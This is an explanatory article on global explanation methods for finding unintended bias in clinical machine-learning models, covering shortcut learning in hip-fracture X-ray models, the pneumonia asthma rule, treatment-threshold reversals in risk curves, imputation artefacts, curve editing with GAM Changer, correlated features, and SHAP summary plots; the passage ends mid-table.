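# Global explanation methods for detecting unintended bias in clinical machine-learning models

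## What unintended bias and global explanation mean

Clinical machine-learning models use a patient's data, such as an X-ray, a skin photograph or a hospital record, to estimate how likely a disease or an outcome is. Developers usually judge them by their accuracy on test cases from the same hospitals that supplied the training cases. A model can score well on these tests while relying on information that should not affect its estimate, because the same misleading pattern appears in both the training and test cases. Global explanation methods summarise how a model behaves across many patients, and researchers use them to look for such faults before a model reaches the clinic.

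*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of such a fault. The team collected 23,602 hip X-rays, about 3% of which showed a fracture, from 9,024 patients of the Mount Sinai health system in New York. They passed the images through a neural network already trained to recognise everyday objects, then trained a simple classifier on the resulting features to detect fractures. It reached an AUC (area under the receiver-operating curve) of 0.78. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen fracture image above a randomly chosen image without a fracture, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Other classifiers trained on the same features identified the scanner model (AUC 1.00) and predicted fairly well whether the X-ray order was marked "priority" (0.79).

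To test whether the fracture score depended on the bone or on the patient's characteristics and care, the team rebuilt the test set. For each X-ray with a fracture, they picked one without a fracture from a similar patient. Matching on age and sex alone left the AUC almost unchanged at 0.76. Matching also on body mass index, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67. Adding the scanner, department, order priority and other details of the care process lowered it to 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). The model had mostly been relying on patient characteristics and details of their care, which an audit limited to age and sex would have missed.

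An earlier hip-fracture model from Adelaide, by Gale and co-workers, did not show this fault. When Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on it, its AUC stayed at 0.99, though they had fewer recorded variables to match on. That model had about twice as many training images and first cropped each one to the hip joint. The matching test works only if somebody has recorded the scanner and the order priority and thought to match on them. In 2019 the largest public X-ray collections did not include these records. Explanation methods are attractive largely because they might reveal a fault that nobody had thought to test for.

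### Four faults under one name

Unintended bias here means a systematic dependence of a model's output on something its designers did not want it to use for the purpose at hand. The narrower terms also depend on the model's purpose. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a correlation is spurious when it ties the label to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. It becomes a shortcut when a model relies on it. Some spurious correlations hold in the world at large, such as the one between age and hip fracture. Others come from how people gathered the data. For example, a particular scanner is correlated with hip fracture only where a hospital happens to send its frailer patients to that machine.

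People use "bias" for at least four different faults in clinical models, and an explanation of the model can help with some much more than others.

The clearest form of unintended bias is reliance on an artefact, a trace of how the data were produced, such as a scanner's signature, a ruler beside a mole, or a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. An explanation can in principle show this bias because the artefact is in the input and the model's output depends on it.

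It is harder to recognise when a model relies on the effects of past care. Medical records contain both an illness and the clinicians' response to it. Badgeley and colleagues cite a finding by Agniel and co-workers that, for 68% of laboratory tests associated with patients' deaths, the timing of the order predicted death better than the result did. A clinician who orders a blood test at three in the morning is probably worried about the patient. An explanation can show that a model depends on the hour of the order, or that it treats asthma as protective in pneumonia, but such a dependence looks like any other clinical predictor until someone who knows the ward explains where it comes from.

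A label can also measure the wrong thing, as when spending is used to measure illness. An explanation is little help here because it describes how inputs lead to the output, and a model can use sensible inputs to predict the wrong quantity. At best, an oddly prominent feature prompts somebody to ask what the label records.

Detecting unequal accuracy between patient groups requires comparing a model's outputs with true outcomes, which an explanation does not contain. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* therefore recommends measuring performance group by group. Any gap still needs interpreting, because it may partly reflect differences in the groups' ages and rates of disease. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) studied a model with a target error rate of 20% for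 wrongly giving a "no finding" result to X-rays without that label. The rate for Black patients was 23%, but it fell to 20% when the test set was resampled so that the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), differences between the groups remained after the same correction.

### Explaining one output and explaining a model

A local explanation accounts for a model's output for one patient or image, while a global explanation accounts for how the model behaves across a whole population or class. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) defines this distinction precisely for one type of explanation, the sufficient reason. A set of features is a sufficient reason for an output if holding those features fixed keeps the output the same, whatever values the other features take. It is a global sufficient reason if this is true for every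 possible input.

The survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) recommends global interpretability for finding out whether a model has learned an artefact, but adds that it is very hard to obtain and that people usually end up explaining individual cases. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) explain in *ExplainReduce* that this is hard because, if a model computes a complicated function, a full description of its behaviour may be as complicated as the function.

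One option is to build a model that people can read. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should do this wherever the stakes are high, rather than explain an opaque model afterwards. If a risk score is the sum of one curve per feature, for example, a doctor can inspect the curves and see how the model produces the score. An explanation added afterwards is separate from the model and usually only approximates it, so it can look reasonable while misdescribing the model. The literature often confuses readable models with explanations added afterwards, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) complained that review papers had "universally failed" to distinguish them.

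Local explanations are easy to produce, but generalising from a small number of them can be very unreliable. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) tested this in *EXSUM* with a language model that classified sentences as positive or negative. Their explanations were SHAP values, which divide an output among the input features. In one sentence, the word "memorable" received a high value, 0.48, but only 3.1% of words more positive than "memorable" received at least as much. A range that covered 90% of those words had to stretch from −0.01 to 1, which is too wide to be a useful rule. Generalising from ten sentences instead of one was still unreliable.

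The same sampling problem applies to clinical models, although this task was not clinical. If a hospital tag appears on 2% of X-rays, a random sample of ten will contain no tagged images about four times in five. A small sample can also hide combinations of features. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) warns that an explanation fitted to sparse data may miss interactions that emerge only over a large part of the input space.

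Choosing the cases more carefully does not solve this problem. When Zhou and colleagues used an algorithm to pick a diverse set of examples, the resulting rules were generally less valid than those from random examples, because common words were under-represented. Rules that started from a prior belief about how the model should work also did poorly. This is a problem for clinical audits, because the reviewers have strong and well-founded beliefs about medicine. Seppäläinen and colleagues also point out that many local explanations may fit a single case almost equally well, so reviewers have to choose among them.

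Combining explanations of individual predictions can hide differences between groups of patients. Suppose a feature raises the predicted risk by ten percentage points in half the patients and lowers it by ten in the other half. Its average effect is zero, and its average absolute effect is ten points, which omits the direction. Neither number shows that there are two groups. *GRANITE* (2026) traces conflicts between global importance methods to such interactions and to dependencies between features, and splits the data into regions where the methods agree. *VARSHAP* (2025) raises a related concern about SHAP, which simulates a missing feature with values drawn from the whole dataset. Even a local SHAP value may therefore reflect an average effect and mislead about a subgroup of patients.

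Seppäläinen and colleagues offer a more careful way to combine local explanations. Their procedure reduces hundreds of these explanations, each a simple model, to as few as five. It can also report coverage, the share of cases that at least one of the five reproduces within a set error. The result is much closer to a global explanation than a set of examples is, because coverage measures how much is left out. In an audit, the uncovered cases are worth examining separately, since they could easily include a rare artefact.

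### Encoding and reliance

A model encodes a feature if someone can read it from the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output. A model relies on a feature if changing only that feature would change the model's output. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a program that screens résumés. The program can acceptably encode an applicant's gender, provided that the score stays the same when only the gender changes.

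A model can encode a patient's sex without relying on it, as a small invented example shows. Let *d* be the amount of fluid visible on a chest X-ray, and let *s* be the patient's sex, +1 for a woman and −1 for a man. The model computes two activations, *a* = *d* + *s* and *b* = *d* − *s*, and outputs (*a* + *b*)/2. For a woman with *d* = 3, the activations are 4 and 2. For a man with the same amount of fluid, they are 2 and 4. The output is 3 for both because *s* cancels, but the activations still encode sex perfectly, since (*a* − *b*)/2 equals *s*. If only the last step changes, to 0.6*a* + 0.4*b*, the output becomes *d* + 0.2*s*, which is 3.2 for the woman and 2.8 for the man. The model now relies on sex, although the activations encode it exactly as before.

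Researchers often test whether a disease model encodes race or sex by freezing the model, attaching a new final layer and training that layer to predict the attribute. Glocker and colleagues argued that success is necessary but not sufficient for showing that the disease model uses this information, since the new layer may weight the activations quite differently from the old one. They compared the procedure to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. This caution matters because positive results are common. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that models for chest X-rays, eye images and skin images all encode demographic attributes.

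In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied six general-purpose image models using 230,697 chest X-rays. For each patient attribute, they subtracted from the activations whatever a linear regression could predict from it, retrained the classifier that detects chest findings, and recorded the loss in AUC. Sex was the easiest attribute to predict from the activations (AUC 0.942), but removing it lowered the classifier's AUC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict (0.774), but removing it caused the largest loss of the 24 attributes, 0.018. Removing race lowered AUC by only 0.0015. Accuracy differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average across nine models, and removing race left that gap almost unchanged, so unequal accuracy need not come from reliance on the group attribute.

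These figures measure reliance only imperfectly. The subtraction removes only linear traces, and a more flexible model could still recover sex with an AUC of 0.97. The team also retrained the classifier after each removal, so a small loss shows that the classifier could do without the information, not that the original one ignored it. A deeper problem is what "all else stayed the same" means for a real X-ray. In the invented model, one can flip *s* alone, but on a real X-ray, sex is correlated with body size and breast tissue, and someone has to decide which of these should change with it.

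### The three questions of an audit

An audit of a clinical model has to determine whether the model relies on a given feature, whether that reliance is wrong for the intended use, and whether it causes harm. Explanations help mainly with the first question. Judging whether the reliance is wrong requires medical knowledge and an understanding of the model's intended use, and judging harm requires evidence of what happens to patients.

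Researchers often conflate different reasons for calling a correlation spurious. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) examined the reasons given in 287 papers. In 126 the reason was that the correlation would not generalise to new data, in 104 that it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it was harmful, and in 53 that a human would not use it. Only 12 used the statistical definition, which is based on causation. A paper could give several reasons, but they are not interchangeable. Age, for example, predicts hip fracture in any hospital, is medically relevant, and is taken into account by radiologists. Of the first four reasons, only harm could count against a fracture model that relies on it.

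Whether a model should use patient and process variables depends on how it will be used. Badgeley and colleagues argue that a fully autonomous system may as well draw on them. But a radiologist who takes the model's score as a reading of the image alone, then adds the patient's age and recent fall to it, counts the same evidence twice. Badgeley's team simulated this by combining the image score with the patient data as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a single model trained on both together and 0.79 for the patient data alone. The double counting reduced performance slightly, but adding the image score still helped. No radiologist took part, and the team did not test the New York model at a hospital with other scanners, where the loss could be much larger.

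## Risk curves in models built to be read

A risk score that adds up one curve per feature is a generalized additive model, or GAM. It is a well-developed example of the readable models that Rudin recommended. It suits hospital records, in which each patient is a row of named values such as age, heart rate and blood test results. For *n* features the formula is

*g*(E[*y*]) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

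E[*y*] is the predicted probability of the outcome, β₀ is a constant, and each function *f* turns the value of one feature into a score. When the outcome is death or survival, *g* converts a probability *q* into log odds, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)). A 10% risk of death has log odds of about −2.2. Adding one point to a score multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises the risk from 10% to 23%.

Some effects depend on two features together. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, found an example in pneumonia patients. Among those with cancer, the risk of death was highest in the youngest adults, while among the rest it rose with age. Developers can add terms for such pairs:

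*g*(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ⱼₖ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ)

A reader can view each pairwise term as a coloured grid with one feature along each side.

### How boosted trees produce the curves

Statisticians first fitted GAMs with splines, which are smooth curves. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) describe in *InterpretML*, builds the curves from small decision trees instead. The program fits a tree to the model's current errors using only the first feature, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve. It then does the same for the next feature, and cycles through them all many times. Because each step is so small, the order of the features hardly matters. After fitting these curves, the program ranks the possible pairs of features by how much they could reduce the remaining errors, and adds the best few. Caruana and colleagues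 repeated the fitting on 100 random resamples of their patients, averaged the results, and used the spread among the 100 versions to calculate error bars for each curve.

Each tree divides the values of one feature into ranges and gives each range a number, so all the trees for a feature add up to a single table. To score a patient, the program looks up one number per term, adds them to the constant and converts the sum to a probability. The plotted curve shows this table, so it is a global explanation that involves no approximation. It holds for every patient, and the terms together account for the whole output. For models without this structure, methods such as SHAP work out each feature's share afterwards.

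Developers also shift each curve so that it averages zero over the training patients. A value above zero then means higher risk than average, and deleting a curve does not raise or lower predictions overall.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997) compared eight methods, each trained on 9,847 patients and tested on another 4,352. Neural networks were the project's most accurate models. On one dataset, they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight.

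Caruana and colleagues explain that the project did not use the neural networks on patients because a different program, which learned readable rules, had produced the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. The rule was accurate for the training data. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would deny asthmatics the care that had lowered their risk.

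The researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they worried that the networks might contain similar faults that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It too had learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight and change it.

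Invented numbers show how the pattern arises. Suppose that 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die without intensive care, that 5% would die with it, and that 90% receive it. The observed death rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%, well below an average of about 11% for all pneumonia patients. A GAM with asthma as its only feature would give it a score of about −0.58, although the right score for an asthmatic without intensive care is about +0.70. Asthma looks protective here whenever more than 60% of asthmatics receive intensive care. More data from the same hospitals would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it. If a hospital then sent its asthmatics home, 20% of them would die, about three times the 6.5% that the model predicted.

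Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets. It covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died, and described each with 46 features. A GAM reached an AUC of 0.854, and adding ten of the 1,035 possible pairwise terms raised this to 0.858. Logistic regression reached 0.843, and two tree-based methods too complex to read, random forests and LogitBoost, reached 0.846 and 0.849. The differences are small, but they show that a readable model was no less accurate than these alternatives here. The 1990s neural networks had beaten logistic regression on this dataset by about 0.02, so the readable model also achieved most of that improvement.

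As expected, the asthma curve sloped the wrong way, with asthma lowering the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which the 1990s project had not recognised as a problem. The team suspected the same cause for all three, since patients with these conditions may seek help sooner and receive more aggressive care. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reported that a history of chest pain cut the odds of death by more than 30%, asthma by 20% and chronic lung disease by 18%, and that these effects did not depend on the type of model. That agreement makes a quirk of the algorithm unlikely, but it does not establish that treatment is the cause, which remains a well-informed guess for chest pain and lung disease.

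Caruana has since told the North Carolina Medical Journal that every model trained on medical data has learned roughly half a dozen things that are true in the data but wrong for the model's intended use. This is an experienced researcher's impression, and he gave no count to support it. The pneumonia model fits the description, since its curves contained several faults besides these three.

### Jumps and reversals

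Treatment can also distort the risk curve of a laboratory value. Clinicians often use round-number thresholds to decide on treatment. APACHE II and SOFA, two widely used severity scores for intensive care, have a cut-off at 3.5 mg/dL for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Lengerich and colleagues simulated how such thresholds affect a risk curve. They modeled four ways a treatment might help, each with the threshold followed either strictly or loosely.

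Suppose untreated risk rises smoothly with a laboratory value, and doctors treat everyone above a threshold that is set too high. Observed risk climbs up to the threshold and then drops suddenly, forming a jump in the curve, because only patients above the threshold receive effective care. If doctors follow the threshold loosely, the share of patients who receive treatment rises gradually. This produces a reversal, in which the curve climbs, peaks and falls, so the sickest patients appear safer than moderately sick ones.

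The team wrote a statistical test for each pattern. To test for a jump at a given value, the program replaces the step in the fitted curve *f* with a straight line between the neighbouring points, which gives a smoothed curve *f*′. It then compares how well the two versions fit the patients' outcomes *Y*, given their features *X*:

*T* = log P(*Y* | *X*, *f*) − log P(*Y* | *X*, *f*′)

A positive *T* means the outcomes fit the jump better than the line. Refitting the model to resampled patients gives a confidence interval. To test for a reversal, the program records whether each stretch of the curve slopes up or down, and a changepoint algorithm looks for where the direction changes. The team counted only peaks, because a valley usually marks a healthy range with danger on both sides.

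They then fitted EBMs to three successive versions of MIMIC, a collection of intensive-care records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The versions contained 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays. The most encouraging result was for blood urea nitrogen, another sign of kidney trouble. In the oldest version, risk rose sharply between 20 and 35 mg/dL and stayed flat up to 100. The rise was much smaller in the newer versions. They attributed this to better treatment and to scores that combine urea with other measurements. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 also faded, but one at 80 remained.

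In all three versions, predicted risk was low in the healthy sodium range of 135 to 145 mEq/L, rose on either side, and fell again above 150. Patients above 155, who are dangerously dehydrated, had a lower predicted risk than patients at 145. Creatinine showed a similar reversal, which grew stronger over time. In the newest version, predicted risk was highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and fell sharply for the most severe cases. A hospital that used such a model to rank patients could divert care from those who need it most.

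For these two reversals, the team checked the explanation against the treatments recorded in the newest version. Patients received more water and electrolyte replacement at the sodium levels where risk fell. The use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis for intensive care, rose steeply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6 mg/dL. This is much better evidence than the shape of the curve alone, but it is still only a correlation in observational data. Some patients with very high creatinine have had failed kidneys and regular dialysis for years, and they may be less acutely ill than someone whose creatinine has just reached 4 mg/dL. The team says that proving cause would require prospective studies, which follow new patients over time. All three versions also come from one hospital, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three hospitals would be.

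Tree-based models can produce jumps in a risk curve where none exist, so jumps need particular caution. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found dips in predicted risk near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225 in the oldest MIMIC data, and attributed them to treatment thresholds. In a separate experiment, they kept the real patients' features but generated new outcomes from a smooth risk curve, and the tree-based models still learned an abrupt jump at 225 and a drop at 175. Two of the three supposed thresholds may therefore be partly artifacts of the fitting method. Resampling the patients guards against jumps caused by a few unusual cases, but not against jumps that tree-based models tend to produce in every fit. Splines can instead smooth out real jumps, and in the real data they removed all three dips.

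### Missing values

Patient records have many gaps, and most learning methods need a number in every cell. Imputation fills these gaps with substitute values. In the pneumonia data, tests that had not been run or were assumed to be normal were recorded as zero. Most patients had a recorded urea level of zero, and the model assigned that value a low risk. At zero, the curve reflects clinicians' judgement that a patient looked too well to need the test.

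The heart-rate curve showed high risk for very slow and very fast hearts, as it should, but also a raised, flat risk in between. In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) traced this to the records. Heart rate was missing, and recorded as zero, for 91% of patients, and no patient had a value between 38 and 125. With no data in the normal range, the model had filled in the risk there from the extremes. It gave a normal pulse a score of 0.22 and a missing pulse −0.04. If a nurse entered a healthy pulse of 80 instead of leaving the field blank, the patient's predicted odds of death would rise by about 30%. Earlier users of the data had not noticed the problem.

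Filling in missing values with the average causes a different fault. The P/F ratio measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Low values are dangerous, and values near 1,000 are good. In the MIMIC data that Chen and colleagues used, 60% of patients had no measurement, mostly because they were breathing well, and their missing values were filled in with the average of the measured ones, 323.6. The risk curve has a deep, narrow dip at that value. The model is right about the healthy patients who make up the majority there, so its overall accuracy barely suffers. But a patient with a measured ratio of 323 has weak lungs and gets the same low risk score. When Chang and colleagues fitted a spline to the same feature, it could not follow the dip. The spline was distorted between 300 and 600 and underestimated the risk across that range.

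Because this kind of fault appears at a known place, a program can search for it. Chen and colleagues measured how sharply each curve bends at each step, flagged about the most extreme 5%, and checked whether a flagged step contained the feature's average. They found such spikes in 4 of 13 continuous features, including one they had missed by eye.

More sophisticated imputation can make the fault harder to see, so a curve without a dip does not prove that the imputation was sound. The team tried two popular methods that estimate a missing value from the patient's other measurements. Both filled in P/F ratios well below 1,000, although the patients missing this value were mostly healthy. This spread the misplaced patients between 0 and 800, where they lowered the predicted risk of people who were truly ill without leaving an obvious dip.

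Training an EBM to predict whether a value is missing can also help developers find out why. For sodium, the EBM had an AUC of 0.98, and the best predictor was whether the patient had a bilirubin result, because the larger blood panel that includes bilirubin always includes sodium too.

Clinicians also seem to distrust averages. In *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning*, Stempfle, James and colleagues (2024) offered French trauma clinicians the average haemoglobin value for a patient whose result was missing. Almost all of the 23 who answered said it did not help them decide, and one wrote that each patient is unique.

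### Editing a curve

Someone who finds a fault in a risk curve can edit the curve directly. Caruana and colleagues describe setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. For heart rate, Chen and colleagues gave the empty normal range the same low score as a missing value. Editing cannot repair the P/F ratio curve, because healthy patients without a measurement and sick patients with one sit at the same point on it. The developers have to give missing values their own code in the data, such as −1, and retrain the model.

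In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) describe GAM Changer, a tool they built to let doctors make such edits on screen. Working with a physician, they set the asthma term of the pneumonia model to zero. In the invented example above, this would raise an asthmatic's predicted risk of death from 6.5% to about 11%, still far below the 20% risk without treatment. The team called the edit conservative for this reason. No one can estimate the right value from data in which almost every asthmatic was treated.

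The team also changed the age curve, in which predicted risk fell steeply after 100, to the level of patients 30 years younger. The drop might be due to chance, because the data included few patients that old, or people who live that long might be unusually robust. The physicians did not want to deny care on such weak evidence, so the team raised the curve to the level of slightly younger patients. In a sample of 5,000 patients, the edit affected 28 and produced two new false alarms, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. The tool also showed that most of the patients affected were women, who live longer.

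A second model predicted which of 26,564 children needed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its risk curve for body temperature had several small dips above 104°F that made no physiological sense, and the physician removed them. If a child died because a dip had kept the model from raising an alarm, the physician said, "then that is a catastrophe". Many of the extremely low blood pressure readings were probably errors, but the same physician raised the predicted risk for children with those readings because a false alarm seemed better than a missed case. Wang and colleagues note that for prostate cancer screening they might edit in the other direction, since false alarms there do more harm.

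These edits depend on clinical values as well as clinical facts, and accuracy on test patients cannot show whether they are right. The test patients received the same treatment as the training patients, so correcting a treatment effect may slightly lower a model's measured accuracy even though it makes the model safer, and a harmful edit may lower it by just as little. One of seven data scientists who tried the tool worried that people could "just add whatever relationship they want". GAM Changer records every edit and can reverse it, but its developers acknowledge that it cannot stop someone from introducing a harmful bias. Following an edited model in use would give better evidence, and the developers planned to do this with the sepsis model at a large hospital.

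### Correlated features

A GAM's curves describe the model exactly, but the data may not determine which curves the model should have. Suppose that every patient with asthma has an inhaler prescription on record and nobody else does, and that the model fits the data best when the two features add a total of −0.6 to these patients' scores. The model could assign −0.3 to each feature, −0.6 to asthma and nothing to the inhaler, or +0.2 to asthma and −0.8 to the inhaler. All three versions make identical predictions. In the last one, the asthma curve looks medically correct, and a doctor who checked only that curve would approve it.

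*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes the general condition, which statisticians call concurvity. If some function *h*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) of one feature nearly equals a sum of functions *h*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) of the others, then adding Δ*h*ᵢ to the curve for *x*ᵢ and subtracting Δ*h*ⱼ from the curve for each *x*ⱼ hardly changes the predictions, for any number Δ. In the paper's simulation, an outcome depended directly on three variables. A model with those three had a test error of 0.528. Replacing one of them with one of its causes gave an error of 0.539, a difference about the size of the variation between repeated runs, so accuracy gave almost no help in choosing between the two explanations.

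If the model has split the effect evenly between asthma and the inhaler, deleting the asthma term repairs only half of the fault. If developers remove the asthma feature and retrain, the whole effect moves to the inhaler, where a reviewer may not think to look. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features and retraining changes the curves of the correlated features that remain. The pneumonia data also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, both of which could carry part of an asthma effect. Anyone editing the model has to check these features, along with any pairwise terms that include asthma. GAM Changer helps with this by listing the features on which the affected patients differ most from everyone else.

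The choice of algorithm affects how much influence a model attributes to each feature. Chang and colleagues compared GAM algorithms on ten datasets, and the best four differed in average AUC by less than 0.002. On records of criminal reoffending, however, some of the models showed a strong effect of race and others almost none. The standard EBM, which takes each feature in turn, differed in overall error by only 0.5% from a "greedy" version, which always picks the most useful feature next, but the greedy version showed little or no effect of race. Its flat curve does prove that changing the recorded race alone would barely change the output, but the model may still treat racial groups differently through correlated features, which the curve does not show. The standard version spreads the effect across more features, which is an advantage in an audit because more of the suspicious features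 show some effect.

*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) tries to make the model select between related features by adding a penalty during training when the outputs of different curves are correlated. In a simulation with the same seven variables that Zhang and colleagues used, the penalised model selected the three that directly affected the outcome. Zhang and colleagues object that the selection is still arbitrary when two features are identical. They would rather give experts several equally accurate models to compare. In the inhaler example, a doctor who saw all three versions would at least learn not to trust the asthma curve.

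### Large models and images

Exact curves are useful only if somebody reads them, and how well doctors or language models read them is a separate question. Caruana and colleagues also built a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 195,901 patients and 3,956 features. It was as accurate as the best unreadable method they tried (both had an AUC of 0.783), but it had more than 4,000 terms. The team did not try to go through them all and instead presented local explanations, showing the six largest terms for each of three patients. They suggest sorting the terms by importance so that experts can start with those that matter most. A fault that affects few patients will rank low on most such lists, but one measure they propose, a term's largest effect on any single patient, would help to move it higher.

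In X-rays, a curve of risk against the brightness of a single pixel would have no clinical meaning, because a pixel at a fixed position may show a rib in one image and lung tissue in the next, whereas age means the same thing in every record. In his interview, Caruana recommended readable models specifically for tabular data. Developers can measure named quantities in an image, such as the width of the heart, and build a GAM on those. However, the GAM would include a curve for a hospital's tag in the corner only if somebody had already thought to measure the tag.

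## Summaries of feature attributions for patient-record models

Developers often model patient records with boosted trees, random forests or neural networks. Unlike sums of curves, these models can combine dozens of features at once and leave no table of scores to plot. Feature attribution methods calculate afterwards how much each feature contributed to one patient's prediction. Researchers then pool these numbers over thousands of patients to get a global explanation. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) describes SHAP as by far the most widely used of these methods in science.

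### Dividing a prediction among the features

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The players are the features, and the payout is the difference between one patient's predicted risk and the average. For *p* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only those features are available. The second bracket is the change in output when feature *i* is added to *S*. The first bracket weights that change so that every order of revealing the features counts equally.

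Suppose the average predicted risk of death is 10%, and an 85-year-old patient has low blood oxygen. The model predicts 14% from her age alone, 20% from her oxygen alone and 30% from both. Age adds 4 points if it is included first and 10 if it is included second, so its Shapley value is the average, 7. Oxygen adds 10 points if included first and 16 if included second, so its value is 13. The two values add up to the 20 points between her predicted risk and the average.

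A trained model requires a value for every feature, so the program has to simulate values for the features outside the subset *S*. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The interventional version takes the values from randomly chosen patients, giving *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*x*_S, *X*_rest)], even if the resulting combination never occurs. The observational version takes them only from patients who match on the features in *S*, giving *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | *X*_S = *x*_S]. Most software uses the interventional version because matching patients are hard to find, and "SHAP" below refers to that version unless stated otherwise.

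### From one patient to a population

The simplest summary is the mean absolute SHAP value, the average of |φᵢ| over all patients. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative contributions from cancelling out. Software usually shows the results as a bar chart, with the largest at the top.

A beeswarm plot has a row for each feature and a dot in that row for each patient. The more the feature raised a patient's prediction, the further right the dot is, and its colour shows whether the feature's value was high or low. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) explains that a beeswarm plot shows the size of an effect separately from the number of patients affected, whereas a bar chart combines the two.

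A dependence plot shows each patient as a dot, with the value of one feature on the horizontal axis and that feature's SHAP value on the vertical axis. If the model is a GAM without pairwise terms, the dots fall exactly on its risk curve. In other models they scatter vertically, because the feature's effect depends on the patient's other features. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) gives an example from a model of 20-year mortality, where colouring the dots by age showed that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people.

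For hospital data, *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (2021) recommends starting with a beeswarm plot and then drawing dependence plots for the features that look interesting. Its plots mark missing values with black dots, so a reader can see whether the model treats an unmeasured value as a sign of health. The plots cannot show this if developers have already imputed the missing values. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found in *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* that the choice of imputation method also changes the SHAP values, and that the method with the lowest prediction error does not always give the most accurate SHAP values.

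Permutation importance, another global method often used alongside SHAP, shuffles one feature's values among the patients and measures how much accuracy the model loses. This requires the true outcomes, which SHAP does not need. If a feature shifts the scores without making them more accurate, its permutation importance is near zero even though the model relies on it. A shortcut that holds in the test data looks important by either measure because it helps the model predict outcomes there.

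Partial dependence sets a feature to the same value for every patient, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values to plot a line. If the feature has opposite effects in different patients, those effects can cancel out and leave the line flat, whereas a SHAP dependence plot would show them as separate bands of dots.

### A dangerous feature that ranks low

Suppose a model predicts the log odds of death as a weighted sum of its features. One feature, a yes/no code that a single ward enters for 2% of patients, has a coefficient of 2. When the code is present, it multiplies the predicted odds of death by 7.4, which raises a 10% risk to 45%. Another feature, an ordinary laboratory value scaled to a standard normal distribution, has a coefficient of 0.3.

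In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, β(*x* − E[*x*]). The code has a coefficient of 2 and appears in 2% of patients, so its SHAP value is 2 × 0.98 = 1.96 for patients who have it and 2 × (−0.02) = −0.04 for everyone else. Its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.02 × 1.96 + 0.98 × 0.04 = 0.078. The laboratory value has a coefficient of 0.3 and lies 0.80 from its mean on average, so its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.24. In a bar chart of these means, the laboratory value's bar is three times as long as the code's, although the code can more than quadruple a patient's risk.

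| Measure, for 10,000 patients | Ward code | Laboratory value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.078 | 0.24 |
| Largest absolute SHAP | 1.96 | about 1.2 |
| Patients whose score changes when the feature is shuffled | 3.9% | nearly all |
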